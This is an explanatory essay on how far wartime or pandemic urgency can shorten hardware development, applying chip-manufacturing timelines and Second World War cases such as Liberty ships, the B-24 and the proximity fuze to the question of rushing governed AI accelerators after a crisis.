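# How far wartime or pandemic urgency shortens hardware development, and whether governed AI chips could be rushed after a crisis

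## How an AI chip is made and which steps can be shortened

During wars and pandemics, governments have several times tried to get new hardware or medicines designed, tested and produced far faster than industry normally manages. They tried it with American ships and aircraft, the proximity fuze and the atomic bomb in the Second World War, and with vaccines and ventilators in 2020. The results varied considerably. AI chips with built-in controls on their use barely exist yet, and the question now is whether their development could be sped up in the same way.

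An AI accelerator is a chip built to train or run AI models. Examples include the graphics processors (GPUs) in data centres. A governed accelerator also has mechanisms that report, verify or limit how or where people use it. An AI crisis is an event that suddenly creates the political will to restrict the use of AI hardware. Governments might want governed accelerators quickly after such a crisis, because they would have few ways to check whether people using ordinary chips were following the restrictions.

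O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe mechanisms that might report how much computing a training run used, prove where a chip is, or slow a chip down when it lacks a valid digital licence. They also see a reason to hurry even without a crisis, because factories are making ordinary accelerators in growing numbers, and those are harder to govern later.

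How soon governed accelerators could matter depends on their lead time, the time from the decision to start until enough of them are in use. A chip's lead time has about ten stages. More engineers can speed up some of these stages, but some can't be shortened at all.

### The stages and their ordinary durations

The first step is specification, which means deciding what the chip must do. For a governed accelerator, this includes what it reports and to whom, which attackers it must withstand, and who may change its rules later. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists 25 requirements for one such system, from accurate timekeeping to compatibility with existing cooling equipment. This stage has no standard duration because it depends on people reaching agreement, and it could become a diplomatic negotiation if rival governments all have to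 trust the chip. A vague specification can also lead to the wrong design. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to "preserve throughput", which can mean one transfer in every clock cycle, an average rate under uneven traffic, or a guaranteed delay when the receiving end is busy. If an engineer or an AI assistant picks the wrong meaning and writes tests for it too, the design can pass every test without the error being noticed.

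In the design stage, engineers describe the chip's logic in a specialised code (register-transfer level, or RTL), and software turns that into a layout of transistors and wires. The speed of this work depends on skilled people and computer time. Published durations differ, in large part because they start and end at different points. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives about 18 months as typical from RTL to the first tests of the finished chip. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* says designing a custom chip from scratch takes 1.5 to 2 years, compared with the nine months those two companies reported for theirs. Petrie and Aarne mention three years from design to rollout for a major change of architecture at Nvidia, the leading designer of AI accelerators, but warn that Nvidia does not publish its timelines.

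The choice of factory also affects the schedule, because a chip design has to suit a particular manufacturing process. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI accelerators, now starts working with customers at least two to three years ahead. On TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said a company adopting an advanced process needs two to three years to prepare, then another one to two years to build up output once it has an approved product. A governed accelerator adapted from an existing chip and made on a familiar process would avoid much of this delay.

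Verification means checking the design, by simulation and mathematical proof, before the chip is manufactured. It happens mostly alongside design rather than after it. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people working on chip projects, found that verification takes roughly half of project time and that most projects run late. Engineers check so much because an error found after manufacture usually means a respin, in which they correct the design and send it through the factory again. Only 5% of the survey's custom-chip respondents said that their first silicon had worked well enough to go to production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens EDA's chief verification scientist put the historical figure at around 30% in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. Siemens sells verification software, and the respondents grade their own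 projects. It also changed its recruitment method in 2024, so the comparison with the older figure is loose. Even so, chips rarely succeed on the first attempt, and a plan for an emergency chip that assumes they will is unrealistic.

Tape-out is when the finished design goes to the factory. This step takes little time, but later changes are slow and expensive because the factory uses the design to make masks, the stencils that print each layer of the circuit. According to ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, a chip on the older 28-nanometre process has 40 to 50 mask layers, and one on a 5-nanometre process may have 100.

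Fabrication comes next, and it is the stage least like software. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) counted between 400 and 1,400 steps in making a finished wafer, the disc of silicon that carries many copies of a chip. The average wafer took about 12 weeks to make, and advanced ones took 14 to 20. Spread over 100 layers, 14 to 20 weeks is between one and one and a half days per layer for coating, exposing, etching, cleaning and inspecting, plus the wait for each machine. These figures are five years old, but nothing suggests that the work has become simple since then. Faster computing helps a little. Wang cites a report by Nvidia, TSMC and the software firm Synopsys of a 40- to 60-fold speed-up in certain mask calculations, but notes that it did not move wafers through the factory any faster.

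In the packaging stage that follows, manufacturers cut the wafer into chips, mount each one on a base, connect it and test it. For an AI accelerator, they also join the chip to stacks of fast memory. The trade publication EMSNow estimates that packaging takes about 6 weeks, which brings the total time from order to delivery to as much as 26 weeks.

When the first chips return, engineers begin bring-up, the first testing and debugging of a new chip. They run real software on the chips at different voltages and temperatures to find problems the simulations missed. Qualification is a separate set of tests that a product must pass before a customer or authority accepts it for use. Wang distinguishes both from production screening, which checks each manufactured unit for defects. Many copies of a correct design can be faulty, and even a sound copy can wear out early. Some of the waiting is deliberate,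 because testing whether a chip survives weeks of running hot takes weeks.

A governed accelerator would need a further kind of qualification, in which someone independent tries to break it. O'Gara and colleagues note that many of the security components a designer might reuse were built for other threats, mostly outsiders stealing a user's secrets. Here the attacker may be the chip's owner, who has the device on a bench, plenty of money and possibly a government's support. There is no customary figure for how long it takes to establish that a chip can withstand such an owner, and the time depends on outside experts and on whoever has to be convinced.

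Refining volume production until a factory gets enough good chips from each wafer, and enough chips overall, takes around 24 weeks, according to EMSNow. Restarting production of a proven design also takes time. *Nvidia's H20 Exports to China Hampered by Manufacturing Delays*, on the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that TSMC had given the production lines for the H20, a processor Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, to other products. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned that making new H20s could take about nine months.

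If the existing factories are not enough, adding capacity takes years instead of months. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, with "no shortcuts". He was answering a question about a possible competitor, so he had some reason to make the business sound slow to enter. But he gave those figures while TSMC was itself in a rush, pulling equipment deliveries forward and heading for the top of its planned $52–56 billion in capital spending for the year. A governed accelerator might not need a new factory if it took over production lines from ordinary accelerators instead of competing with them for space.

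The last stage is replacing the installed base, meaning all the hardware of a kind already in use. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Petrie and Aarne estimate that older accelerators stop being useful for frontier AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation launches. Even if nobody discards the older chips, they become a small share of a fast-growing total. The estimate therefore depends on continued rapid buying, and Petrie and Aarne say that slower growth would lengthen the wait. A government alarmed enough to demand governed chips might also restrict data centre construction, which would keep the older chips important for longer. A retrofit, which adds a device or function to existing hardware, avoids the wait. This largely explains why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives lead times of one to three years for secure add-ons,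 while Petrie and Aarne give nearly eight years for built-in controls.

### Five ways urgency can save time

The most obvious way to shorten development is to add money and staff. This helps when the work can be divided, as much of design and verification can, because separate teams can take separate blocks and more computers can run more simulations. It stops helping when everyone is waiting for the same thing. Wang describes a modern version in which AI agents propose design changes faster than the simulators, software licences and human reviewers can handle them, so there are more candidate designs but fewer accepted ones.

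AI tools are in effect a very large addition of staff, and chip-software companies report large gains from them. Synopsys has announced a workflow that produces checked RTL up to 50 times faster, and its rival Cadence says it has cut a validation loop from five weeks to under a day. Wang objects that each figure covers a selected task. He works through a hypothetical project in which design goes four times faster and verification twice as fast, with small gains elsewhere, and the total time to a qualified chip falls by 32%. His inputs are assumptions and real projects will differ, but the time needed to manufacture the chip limits the overall saving in any project.

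Overlapping stages means starting a later stage, such as production, before an earlier one, such as testing, has finished. It saves time without making any single task quicker. But the earlier stage may reveal a problem that undoes work already done in the later one.

Companies are reluctant to take that gamble with their own money. A government can instead spend at risk, which means paying for production before anyone knows whether the product works, and absorb a loss that a firm could not. The semiconductor industry routinely takes a related risk by committing money to factories years before it can be sure of the demand. Asked in January 2026 whether that demand was real, Wei replied "I'm also very nervous about it", and said that careless investment on such a scale would be a disaster for TSMC. If TSMC is this cautious about chips its customers are eager to buy, it is unlikely to give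 much production capacity to an untested governed accelerator unless somebody else guarantees payment.

A priority order is a government order that a supplier must fill before its other business. The standard example comes from the US Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War. Most of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it. It lets the president require companies to accept certain contracts for national defence and put them first, and it defines national defence to include emergency preparedness. Federal rules give these contracts one of two ratings. A "DO" order goes ahead of all unrated business, and a "DX" order also goes ahead of DO orders. A contractor passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so a priority for a finished machine also covers its parts. Another part of the Act lets the government lend money or promise purchases so that firms will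 expand capacity, which is a form of spending at risk.

For chips, the power has two limits. First, it reorders the queue without adding machines, so moving some wafers forward delays others. Factories already run urgent batches, known as hot lots, that skip the wait at each machine. An order of this kind could turn governed accelerators into hot lots, but the processing itself would take as long as before. Second, an American order could bind Nvidia, and through Nvidia influence what TSMC makes, but it could not compel a factory in Taiwan. In 2021 all of the world's most advanced chip manufacturing capacity was in Taiwan and South Korea, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. TSMC's first Arizona factory has been in volume production since late 2024, and TSMC expects the second to follow in the second half of 2027, but in January 2026 the company was still seeking permits for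 its first advanced packaging plant there.

The industry dislikes government allocation. During the 2021 chip shortage, the Semiconductor Industry Association told the Department of Commerce that allocation would not help, because the cause was rising demand everywhere rather than misallocation. This argument is reasonable for a general shortage, though it comes from companies that would lose the right to choose their customers. It has less force against a priority for governed accelerators, which would aim to favour one kind of chip over another rather than raise total supply.

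Lastly, governments can relax rules. They can skip competitive bidding, speed up building permits, accept shorter tests or allow provisional use while testing continues. Some rules add months and protect against little, but others exist because products once failed. For governed accelerators, the security evaluation is the hardest requirement to relax safely, because a chip with an undiscovered security flaw otherwise works normally, and attackers may find the flaw first.

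### A worked critical path

The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and its length is the shortest possible schedule. Suppose an accelerator needs 12 months of design, 6 of verification, 5 of fabrication (including packaging), 6 of testing and 9 to build up production. These are round, illustrative numbers, but all are close to the ordinary durations above. If the steps are done strictly in order, they take 38 months.

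If a government pays for more engineers and design time halves, the total falls to 32 months. If it also pays to build up production during testing, the six months of testing overlap with the nine months of build-up, and the total falls to 26. Adding staff does not shorten the five months of fabrication. Testing is then no longer on the critical path, because it finishes three months before the build-up does. Cutting it from six months to three would leave the total at 26. The government could instead use the three spare months to test more thoroughly.

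If a test fails, the chips made during testing have to be scrapped. Suppose engineers find a serious flaw at month 20, three months into testing, and correct it almost immediately. New chips come back from the factory at month 25. If testing and build-up then restart together, the programme ends at month 34, compared with month 40 if build-up waits until testing is finished. Overlapping the two still saves six months, but the government loses the money spent on three months of scrapped production, as well as factory time that other customers could have used.

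Cutting verification is a worse way to save time. Wang writes expected delivery time as the time for a clean first pass plus, for each possible problem, its probability multiplied by the delay it causes. If a respin adds seven months (five of fabrication and two of repeated tests), and cutting two months of verification raises the chance of needing one from 50% to 80%, the expected delay grows by 0.3 × 7, or 2.1 months, which is slightly more than the time saved. In a field where nearly all projects already need more than one attempt, extra checking before tape-out may be the fastest option.

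By the same calculation, even if AI design tools cut design and verification time to zero, fabrication, testing and build-up would still take 20 months in sequence, or 14 months if they overlapped.

### Three measures of speed

There are at least three ways to measure how long a hurried programme took, and people often quote the most flattering one. They are the time to a first working unit; the time to approval, when whoever is responsible accepts the product for use; and the time to useful numbers, when enough units are in service to make a difference. The figures below give all three for the imaginary accelerator, in months from the decision to start, assuming that the first chips work when they arrive.

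| Schedule | First working unit | Approval | Useful numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps in sequence | 23 | 29 | 38 |
| Design time halved | 17 | 23 | 32 |
| Design time halved, production built up during testing | 17 | 23 | 26 |

Overlapping changes only the last column. Measuring only the time to a first prototype would therefore miss the benefit of spending at risk, while looking only at deliveries could lead an observer to credit engineers with time that government spending saved. Tape-out, which chip companies like to announce, comes before all three milestones in the table.

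How many units are useful also depends on the product. A few hundred ventilators can matter to one city, and two atomic bombs were enough for wartime use. Governed accelerators have to be measured by their share of the world's AI computing power, so large deliveries would just be starting after the 26 months in the table, and most of the installed chips would still need to be replaced.

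## American ships and aircraft in the Second World War

The Liberty ship and the B-24 bomber are among the best-known examples of American speed in the Second World War. In both cases, engineers had finished much of the slowest work before the rush began. By the autumn of 1940, German submarines were sinking British merchant ships faster than British yards could replace them, so Britain sent a small mission of shipbuilders to North America to order 60 cargo ships. The plans they carried became the basis of the Liberty ship.

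### The Liberty ships

The design was deliberately unambitious. Bourneuf (1990), in *Workhorse of the Fleet*, traces it to the *Dorington Court*, a cargo steamer that a yard in Sunderland had already built. The mission's version had a familiar type of steam engine and a speed of only 11 knots. Nobody had built that exact version before, but it required no new inventions. In 1941 the US Maritime Commission, the agency responsible for merchant shipbuilding, made an adapted version the centre of its own emergency programme. Thompson (1999), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, counts 2,699 Liberty ships from 16 yards over four years, by far the largest production run of a single class.

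The first Liberty ships were slow to build. The *Patrick Henry* took 150 days to reach its launch in September 1941, according to *Liberty Ship SS Robert E. Peary built in 4 days*, and its builders were putting up the shipyard at the same time. War History Online's *Baltimore's Liberty Ship Legacy* reports that the first batch took around 230 days each to complete. By the middle of the war the average had fallen to 42 days, according to Maritime Reporter (2014), and the French Ministry of Culture's *Liberty ship* gives an average of 70 days for the whole programme. Some of these figures may run only to launch and others to completion, after fitting out, but the fall is too large for that difference to explain it.

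The Liberty ship *Robert E. Peary* was built in record time. Rickard (2025), in *Liberty Ship Robert E Peary being launched*, says that Henry Kaiser's yard at Richmond, California, launched it less than five days after laying the keel and delivered it after seven days and 14 hours. Maritime Reporter calls this a publicity stunt. Both times are counted from the laying of the keel, so they leave out earlier work on large sections of the ship. The yard also put an extraordinary number of workers on the job at once. An average Liberty ship needed 592,000 hours of work, according to SS John W. Brown's *The Yards That Built Liberty Ships*. Doing that much work in seven and a half days would take nearly 10,000 people working eight hours a day.

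The ordinary ships are better evidence, and the yards gained most of their speed by reorganising the work. They welded the hulls instead of riveting them, and they prefabricated large sections. As Thompson explains, this moved much of the construction off the ways, the berths where hulls are built before launch. A berth holds one ship at a time, so it yields one or two ships a year if each occupies it for 230 days, and eight or nine if each occupies it for 42. Companies also built new yards, which they could lay out for this way of working, and started building ships before the yards were finished. At Richmond, some ships were ready before the yard was, according to Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade*. The yards then built the same ship hundreds of times.

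All this took people and materials from the rest of the war effort. Bourneuf estimates that ships and shipyards needed more than 1.5 million additional workers, and their suppliers at least another million, while competing with other arms makers for steel, copper and machine tools.

### Cracked hulls

Many of the welded ships cracked, and a few broke in two. *US built merchant ship structural failures* (Sinclair, 2008) gives the totals from the official investigation. By April 1946, 1,442 incidents of cracking had been reported on 972 of some 5,000 ships built for the Maritime Commission. That is almost one ship in five, though the figure includes minor cracks and ships other than Liberty ships.

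The investigating board reported in 1946 that the hulls fractured because they contained notches (sharp corners or flaws where stress concentrates) and were made of steel that tended to snap at a notch in the cold instead of stretching. Some notches came from the design, such as the square corners of the cargo hatches, and others from poor welding. A crack in a riveted hull often stops at the edge of a plate, but in a welded hull it can run into the next plate because the metal is continuous. The Ship Structure Committee, a federal research body, later examined a similar failure in another ship and saw no need to change the board's conclusions.

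Haste was only partly to blame for the fractures. In an early version of his study, Thompson (1997) found that output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, rose along with the probability that a ship would develop serious fractures, which suggests that the yard gained some of its speed by doing worse work. But the brittle steel and square hatch corners came from ordinary practice, and a slower yard could have used both. Haste probably did more harm by putting so many ships in the water before anyone understood the fault. By September 1944, cracks had been reported in 558 ships. Williams and Ellinger were still investigating the broken steel for the National Bureau of Standards more than three years after the war (*Fractured Steel Plates Removed from Welded Ships*, 1949).

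Accepting the risk of cracks was still reasonable. In 1941 and 1942 the Allies lost 2,963 ships to German submarines and surface raiders, while the United States built 863 replacements, according to *Liberty Ship SS Robert E. Peary built in 4 days*. A cargo ship that might crack was far more useful than a sound one that arrived two years later. Cracks were also visible, and yards could repair them, round off the hatch corners and add riveted straps to stop them from spreading.

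### Willow Run

The Ford Motor Company's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, took much longer to become useful. President Roosevelt approved a plan for new government bomber plants in November 1940. According to "Expansion of Aircraft Production," a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, Ford was to make 100 kits of parts a month for the B-24, a four-engine bomber designed by Consolidated. Consolidated and Douglas would assemble the kits at new plants in Texas and Oklahoma. In 1941, after Roosevelt accepted a target of 500 heavy bombers a month from the whole industry, planners roughly tripled the size of Willow Run and raised its monthly target to 150 kits and 200 complete aircraft.

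The first Ford-built B-24 came off the line on 15 May 1942, 18 months after Roosevelt's approval (Swopes, 2022, *Willow Run Airplane Plant*). Ford had boasted that it would build a bomber an hour. The plant reached that rate in April 1944, when it produced 453 aircraft in 468 working hours, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, though another page from the same museum gives March. By either date, the plant reached its planned rate about 40 months after approval, more than twice as long as it took to produce a first aircraft.

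Ford set out to build bombers as it built cars, with a full assembly line from the beginning. According to *The Production Record*, another chapter of the official history, Ford got into production later than most aircraft makers and needed more of their help than it had expected. Car factories relied on designs staying the same for at least a year, but the B-24's design changed constantly in response to combat reports. The Henry Ford's *Building the B-24 Center Wing in Record Time* describes these changes as poorly suited to a standardised line. Experienced managers were also scarce. Between late 1938 and late 1943, the average workforce at the top five airframe makers grew from 3,500 to more than 100,000.

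The Army Air Forces (AAF) kept the design changes off the assembly line where it could, which let production continue while requirements were still changing. Factories built a standard aircraft and sent it to a modification centre, where mechanics retrofitted it with armour, guns or radar for the region where it would fight. The AAF eventually used 28 of these centres, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak.

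Willow Run eventually produced about 8,700 B-24s, including kits, which was nearly half of all those built. But neither it nor the other new plants contributed much in the first year after the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 brought the United States into the war. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, none of the combat-aircraft plants authorised since June 1940 had delivered an aircraft by the day of the attack, and none reached full production before 1943. In December 1942 the AAF's commander, General Henry Arnold, told his staff that four of the plants were running at 20% of capacity or less.

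The United States relied mainly on older factories in the first year of war, and could do so partly because Britain and France had paid to expand them. According to the official history, these foreign orders brought forward peak American production by as much as a year. The American government's money came more slowly. In the summer of 1940 Congress cut the permitted profit on aircraft contracts from 12% to 8%, and manufacturers refused to sign. Seven weeks after Congress voted $400 million for 4,000 aircraft, the War Department had contracts for 33. The deadlock ended in October, when Congress replaced the limit with a tax on excess profits and let companies write off new plants over five years. From 1940 to 1945 the government paid for 89% of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants.

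### Aircraft begun before Pearl Harbor

Factories took this long to build up production of a bomber that had first flown in 1939, so a completely new aircraft was likely to take longer still. Historians often say that the United States fought the war with aircraft it had designed or ordered before Pearl Harbor. *AAF Aircraft of World War II*, part of *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, makes this claim about every aircraft the AAF used, and adds that the interval between conception and combat was rarely under three years, and often five or more, despite intensive efforts to shorten it. The dates for the main combat types support the claim.

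| Aircraft | Design or order | Later dates |
|---|---|---|
| B-17 heavy bomber | 1933–34 | First flight July 1935; reached combat units in 1939 |
| P-39 and P-40 fighters | 1936–37 | In production by 1941 |
| A-20 light bomber | 1937, for France | First flight 1938; production 1939 |
| P-38 fighter | 1937 | First tests January 1939; 69 on hand in December 1941 |
| B-25 medium bomber | February 1938 | Production February 1941 |
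| B-24 heavy bomber | January 1939 | First flight December 1939; production 1941 |
| B-26 medium bomber | September 1939 | First flight November 1940; production early 1941 |
| B-29 very heavy bomber | January 1940 | First flight September 1942; first deliveries July 1943 |
| P-47 fighter | 1940 | First flight May 1941; combat April 1943 |
| P-51 fighter | 1940, for Britain | Production late 1941; first long US escort mission December 1943 |
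| P-61 night fighter | November 1940 | First flight May 1942; combat 1944 |
| A-26 light bomber | January 1941 | First flight July 1942; combat 1944 |

The claim depends on counting from the start of design, because three of these types, the B-29, P-61 and A-26, had not yet flown when Japan attacked. The table also leaves out the Navy, whose most important late design was the F6F Hellcat fighter. The Navy ordered a prototype in June 1941 and had the aircraft in combat a little over two years later, which is unusually fast but still fits the pattern.

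The exceptions were simpler machines or adaptations. The AAF held a design competition for gliders in June 1941, began buying the winner early in 1942 and received it that autumn. The glider was wooden and had no engine or guns. The AAF also bought small civilian planes to spot artillery targets. More ambitious projects that began later came too late for the war. Arnold approved a long-range reconnaissance aircraft, the F-11, in October 1943 against his staff's advice. The first one arrived after the fighting had ended and fell short of its specifications.

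The P-51 fighter shows how much time could be saved by adapting an existing design. The original aircraft performed poorly at high altitude, so in the autumn of 1942 Major Thomas Hitchcock, an American attaché in London, recommended fitting it with the British Merlin engine, which Packard was already making in the United States. By November the AAF had ordered about 2,200. The new engine delayed production over the winter, but in December 1943 the fighters escorted bombers 490 miles to Kiel and back, and by March they were reaching Berlin. Going from the proposal to long-range escort missions took around 14 months because the airframe and engine already existed. Arnold later admitted that the AAF was at fault for not using the aircraft sooner. The comparable approach for governed accelerators would be to add controls to a chip already in production.

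The AAF also saved time by overlapping stages, buying both the B-25 and the B-26 without waiting for a prototype. The B-25 became a favourite with its pilots, but the B-26 had so many accidents, some fatal, that crews called it the "Widow Maker". Arnold appointed a board of investigation in March 1942, and the AAF halted production until Martin, the manufacturer, had changed the design, including enlarging the wing. The B-26 faced two more proposals to scrap it, but became a successful bomber after pilot training improved greatly. The AAF could not have predicted from the two programmes' schedules which aircraft would give it trouble.

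The AAF took the same gamble on a far larger scale with the B-29. By the month of the bomber's first flight, it had ordered 1,644 of them, and new factories were being built to produce them. Engine problems disrupted plans for three years. *The Production Record* says the aircraft in effect had its service testing in combat, and one modification centre in Alabama put most of its 8,000 to 9,000 workers onto fixing it. But the AAF accepted 3,763 B-29s by the end of August 1945, and they could bomb Japan from 1,600 miles away. In 1940 nobody could know which bomber would need a backup, so the AAF had also ordered a competing design, the B-32, on the same day as the experimental B-29. Both first flew in the same month, but the backup was expensive and only 15 B-32s saw combat.

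### The learning curve

Once production started, each aircraft took less work than the last. Boeing's Seattle plant needed 35,400 hours of labour for a B-17 in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later. Republic cut the hours for a P-47 from 22,200 to 9,100 over the same period. Economists describe this pattern with a learning curve:

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first × n^(−b)

The exponent b measures how quickly costs fall. Each time total output doubles, unit cost is multiplied by 2^(−b). If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then 2^(−b) = 0.8, and b is about 0.32. The 100th unit then costs 100^(−0.32), or about 23%, as much as the first. If the first aircraft took 100,000 hours to build, the second would take 80,000, the 100th about 23,000 and the 200th about 18,000. Most of the saving comes early, because each further 20% cut requires the factory to build as many new units as it has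 built so far.

Repetition makes this possible. Workers get used to a task, managers find a better order for the steps, and engineers design tools for jobs they have watched go wrong. None of that can happen before the first unit is built, so when n is 1, the formula gives the cost of the first unit, however large b is. Engineers design an aircraft once, and a major redesign sends some of the factory's work back to the beginning of the curve, which is one reason the AAF tried to keep changes off the assembly line. A chip factory improves in a similar way, getting more good chips from each wafer, so a large order for governed accelerators might speed up manufacturing, but it would not shorten the first design or the first security evaluation.

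One weakness of the formula is that it attributes the whole fall in cost to experience, although factories were buying better equipment at the same time.

### Did the rush make industry more productive?

American factories produced 45 times as much aircraft by weight in 1944 as in 1940. The larger part of the increase came from hiring. According to figures in *The Production Record*, the workforce grew perhaps sixteenfold, so output per worker rose a little under threefold. *The Production Record* nevertheless gives the most credit to new production techniques, which were essential because they allowed factories to use people who had never built an aircraft.

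Economists still dispute how much of the rise in output per worker came from learning. Yards could also build ships with fewer hours of labor by buying more equipment or welding less carefully. Thompson (2001) studied Liberty ships using National Archives records of the yards' investment in equipment and of the ships' later fractures. He found that accounting for this investment changes estimates of the learning rate, and that part of the measured productivity gain came at the expense of quality.

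Aircraft plants provide better evidence that urgency itself can help. Ilzetzki (2024), in *Learning by Necessity*, used archival records of individual production lines. The military might have sent more orders to plants that were already efficient, so he studied shifts in demand between aircraft with different strategic roles. When the military needed more of one type, its makers got more orders regardless of how efficient they were. Productivity rose in response, mostly in plants already short of capacity, which improved their methods, sent more work to outside firms and reduced absenteeism. Plants with spare capacity mainly used more of it.

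The effect was useful but limited. In an early presentation of the work, Ilzetzki (2021) estimated that productivity rose 0.2% for each 1% rise in demand. If that ratio held for large changes, doubling the demand on a plant would make it about 15% more productive, so it would still need many more workers and machines to double its output.

*The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) argues that the war made manufacturing as a whole less productive. Field measures total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to make it. It fell by 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944 and by 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945, for total falls of roughly 11% and 19%. Wartime output is hard to value because factories were making such different products, so his comparison of two peacetime years, 1941 and 1948, is more reliable. It shows a fall of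 1.4% a year, or about 9% in all. *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (Field, 2018) argues that the skills gained in mass-producing ships and bombers had little value afterwards, because the country never again needed that mix of products. In *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, Rockoff finds the case persuasive, and surprising to anyone used to accounts of a production miracle.

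Field's results are compatible with Ilzetzki's. A bomber plant can improve every month while manufacturing as a whole gets worse, because thousands of other firms have stopped making familiar products or are waiting for materials that the bomber plant has taken. A government that badly needs one product may accept that loss, as the American government did. It also paid for much capacity that it never used. Surplus machine tools were piling up by mid-1943, and one new aircraft plant in New Orleans cost more than $23 million but produced only two transport planes before the war ended.

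## The proximity fuze and the atomic bomb

American factories mostly built ships and aircraft that engineers had designed before the rush, so the proximity fuze and the atomic bomb are better tests of how fast a country at war can develop something new. The fuze is also the closest wartime match to an AI chip, because it was a complicated electronic device that the armed forces wanted by the million.

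A fuze is the part of a shell that sets off the explosive. In 1940 anti-aircraft gunners used contact fuzes, which worked only if the shell hit the aircraft, and time fuzes, which set off the shell after a delay the crew had to estimate before firing. A proximity fuze sets off the shell when it passes close enough to the target for its fragments to do damage.

The American fuze did this with a small radio set that transmitted continuously. A nearby aircraft reflected some of the waves, and because the shell was moving towards it, they returned at a slightly higher frequency. Mixing the outgoing and returning waves produced a beat, a signal at the difference between the two frequencies:

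beat frequency ≈ 2 × closing speed ÷ wavelength

If a shell approaches its target at 600 metres a second and its radio waves are 2 metres long, the beat is 600 cycles a second, which a simple amplifier can handle. The beat grew stronger as the shell got closer, and at about 70 feet it was strong enough to trip an electronic switch and fire the detonator.

Building a radio that could survive being fired from a gun was much harder. Rowland and Boyd (1953) write in *VT Fuzes*, a chapter of the official history of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, that the fuze had to fit into a space about the size of a pint milk bottle, withstand 20,000 times the acceleration of gravity, and then spin almost 500 times a second. It contained five vacuum tubes, fragile glass parts that did the job transistors do now.

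Several countries had already tried to develop a proximity fuze. According to Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963), the Bureau of Ordnance had considered an infrared fuze for a decade before the war but could not solve the engineering problems. The Naval Historical Center's *Radio Proximity (VT) Fuzes*, a collection of official reports, dates German work to the early 1930s and British work to 1939 at the latest. The British concentrated on bombs and rockets because they thought a fuze for guns could not be made during the war. In September 1940, a British mission led by Sir Henry Tizard shared their results with the Americans.

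### From request to first combat

The Bureau of Ordnance asked for a proximity fuze on 12 August 1940. The request went to the National Defense Research Committee, a new government body of scientists and officers. Within two weeks, the committee had set up a group under the physicist Merle Tuve.

Tuve's group began with the tubes, the part most likely to make the project impossible. They dropped small hearing-aid tubes on concrete, spun them in centrifuges, and found some of them surprisingly strong. According to Porter's *Recollections on the Development of Radio-Controlled Proximity Fuzes*, the group, which he had joined in 1940, then fired tubes straight up from a homemade gun, dug them out with posthole diggers and looked at what had broken. Meanwhile they investigated acoustic, photoelectric and other kinds of fuze. By the spring of 1941 a photoelectric version was almost finished, but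 it worked only in daylight, so the group concentrated on radio.

The official accounts give these dates:

| Stage | Date | Months since the request |
|---|---|---|
| Radio transmitter works throughout a shell's flight | April 1941 | 8 |
| Complete fuze works at the end of its flight | September 1941 | 13 |
| 52% of a pilot batch work; Navy orders pilot production | January 1942 | 17 |
| First firing at a full-size aircraft target | April 1942 | 20 |
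| Trial at sea against drones | August 1942 | 24 |
| Full-scale production begins | September 1942 | 25 |
| First enemy aircraft shot down | January 1943 | 29 |
| Output exceeds 40,000 a day | End of 1944 | 52 |

The fuze worked about half the time by January 1942, but it was not yet safe to fire from a crewed ship. It needed a clockwork delay to stop the shell from exploding just outside the muzzle, and engineers did not have a satisfactory one until the middle of the year. In August the cruiser USS *Cleveland* destroyed all three available drones with four bursts on the first day of a trial planned to last several days. Howeth, who was on board, gives the same account, though Porter remembered the firing lasting into a second day. On 5 January 1943 the USS *Helena* shot down a Japanese dive bomber with its second salvo.

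### Failure rates and testing

The Bureau of Ordnance agreed to accept fuzes that worked only 50% of the time, a rate that was ridiculously low by its normal standards, according to Rowland and Boyd, because even these would be far better than time fuzes. Combat results supported the decision. In 1943, about a quarter of the 36,370 five-inch anti-aircraft rounds fired had proximity fuzes, and the Navy credited them with 51% of the kills, which makes each roughly three times as effective as a round with a time fuze. Gunners may have inflated this ratio by saving the new shells for better chances. The advantage rose to about four to one as the fuze improved.

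The Navy was much stricter about muzzle bursts than about duds, because a muzzle burst could kill the gun crew while a dud only wasted a shell. Its limit was one muzzle burst in a million rounds, according to *APL and the VT Fuze*, a history from the Applied Physics Laboratory, which Johns Hopkins University set up in 1942 to house Tuve's growing group. Similarly, a government rushing to produce governed accelerators could accept many chips that stop working, but not a flaw that lets owners switch off the controls.

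Testing a fuze meant firing it, so engineers had to judge each batch from a sample. During the first month of production the Navy flew 10% of each day's fuzes from California to Virginia for test firing. Testing used up 1.8 million of the 22 million fuzes made during the war, according to Kolakowski's *Naval Proving Ground at Dahlgren and the Hidden History of the VT*. Tuve's engineers fired 5 or 20 fuzes for a quick trial and up to 100 when they needed statistics. If half of all fuzes work, a sample of 20 will usually contain between 6 and 14 good ones, too wide a range to show a modest improvement. A sample of 100 will usually contain between 40 and 60.

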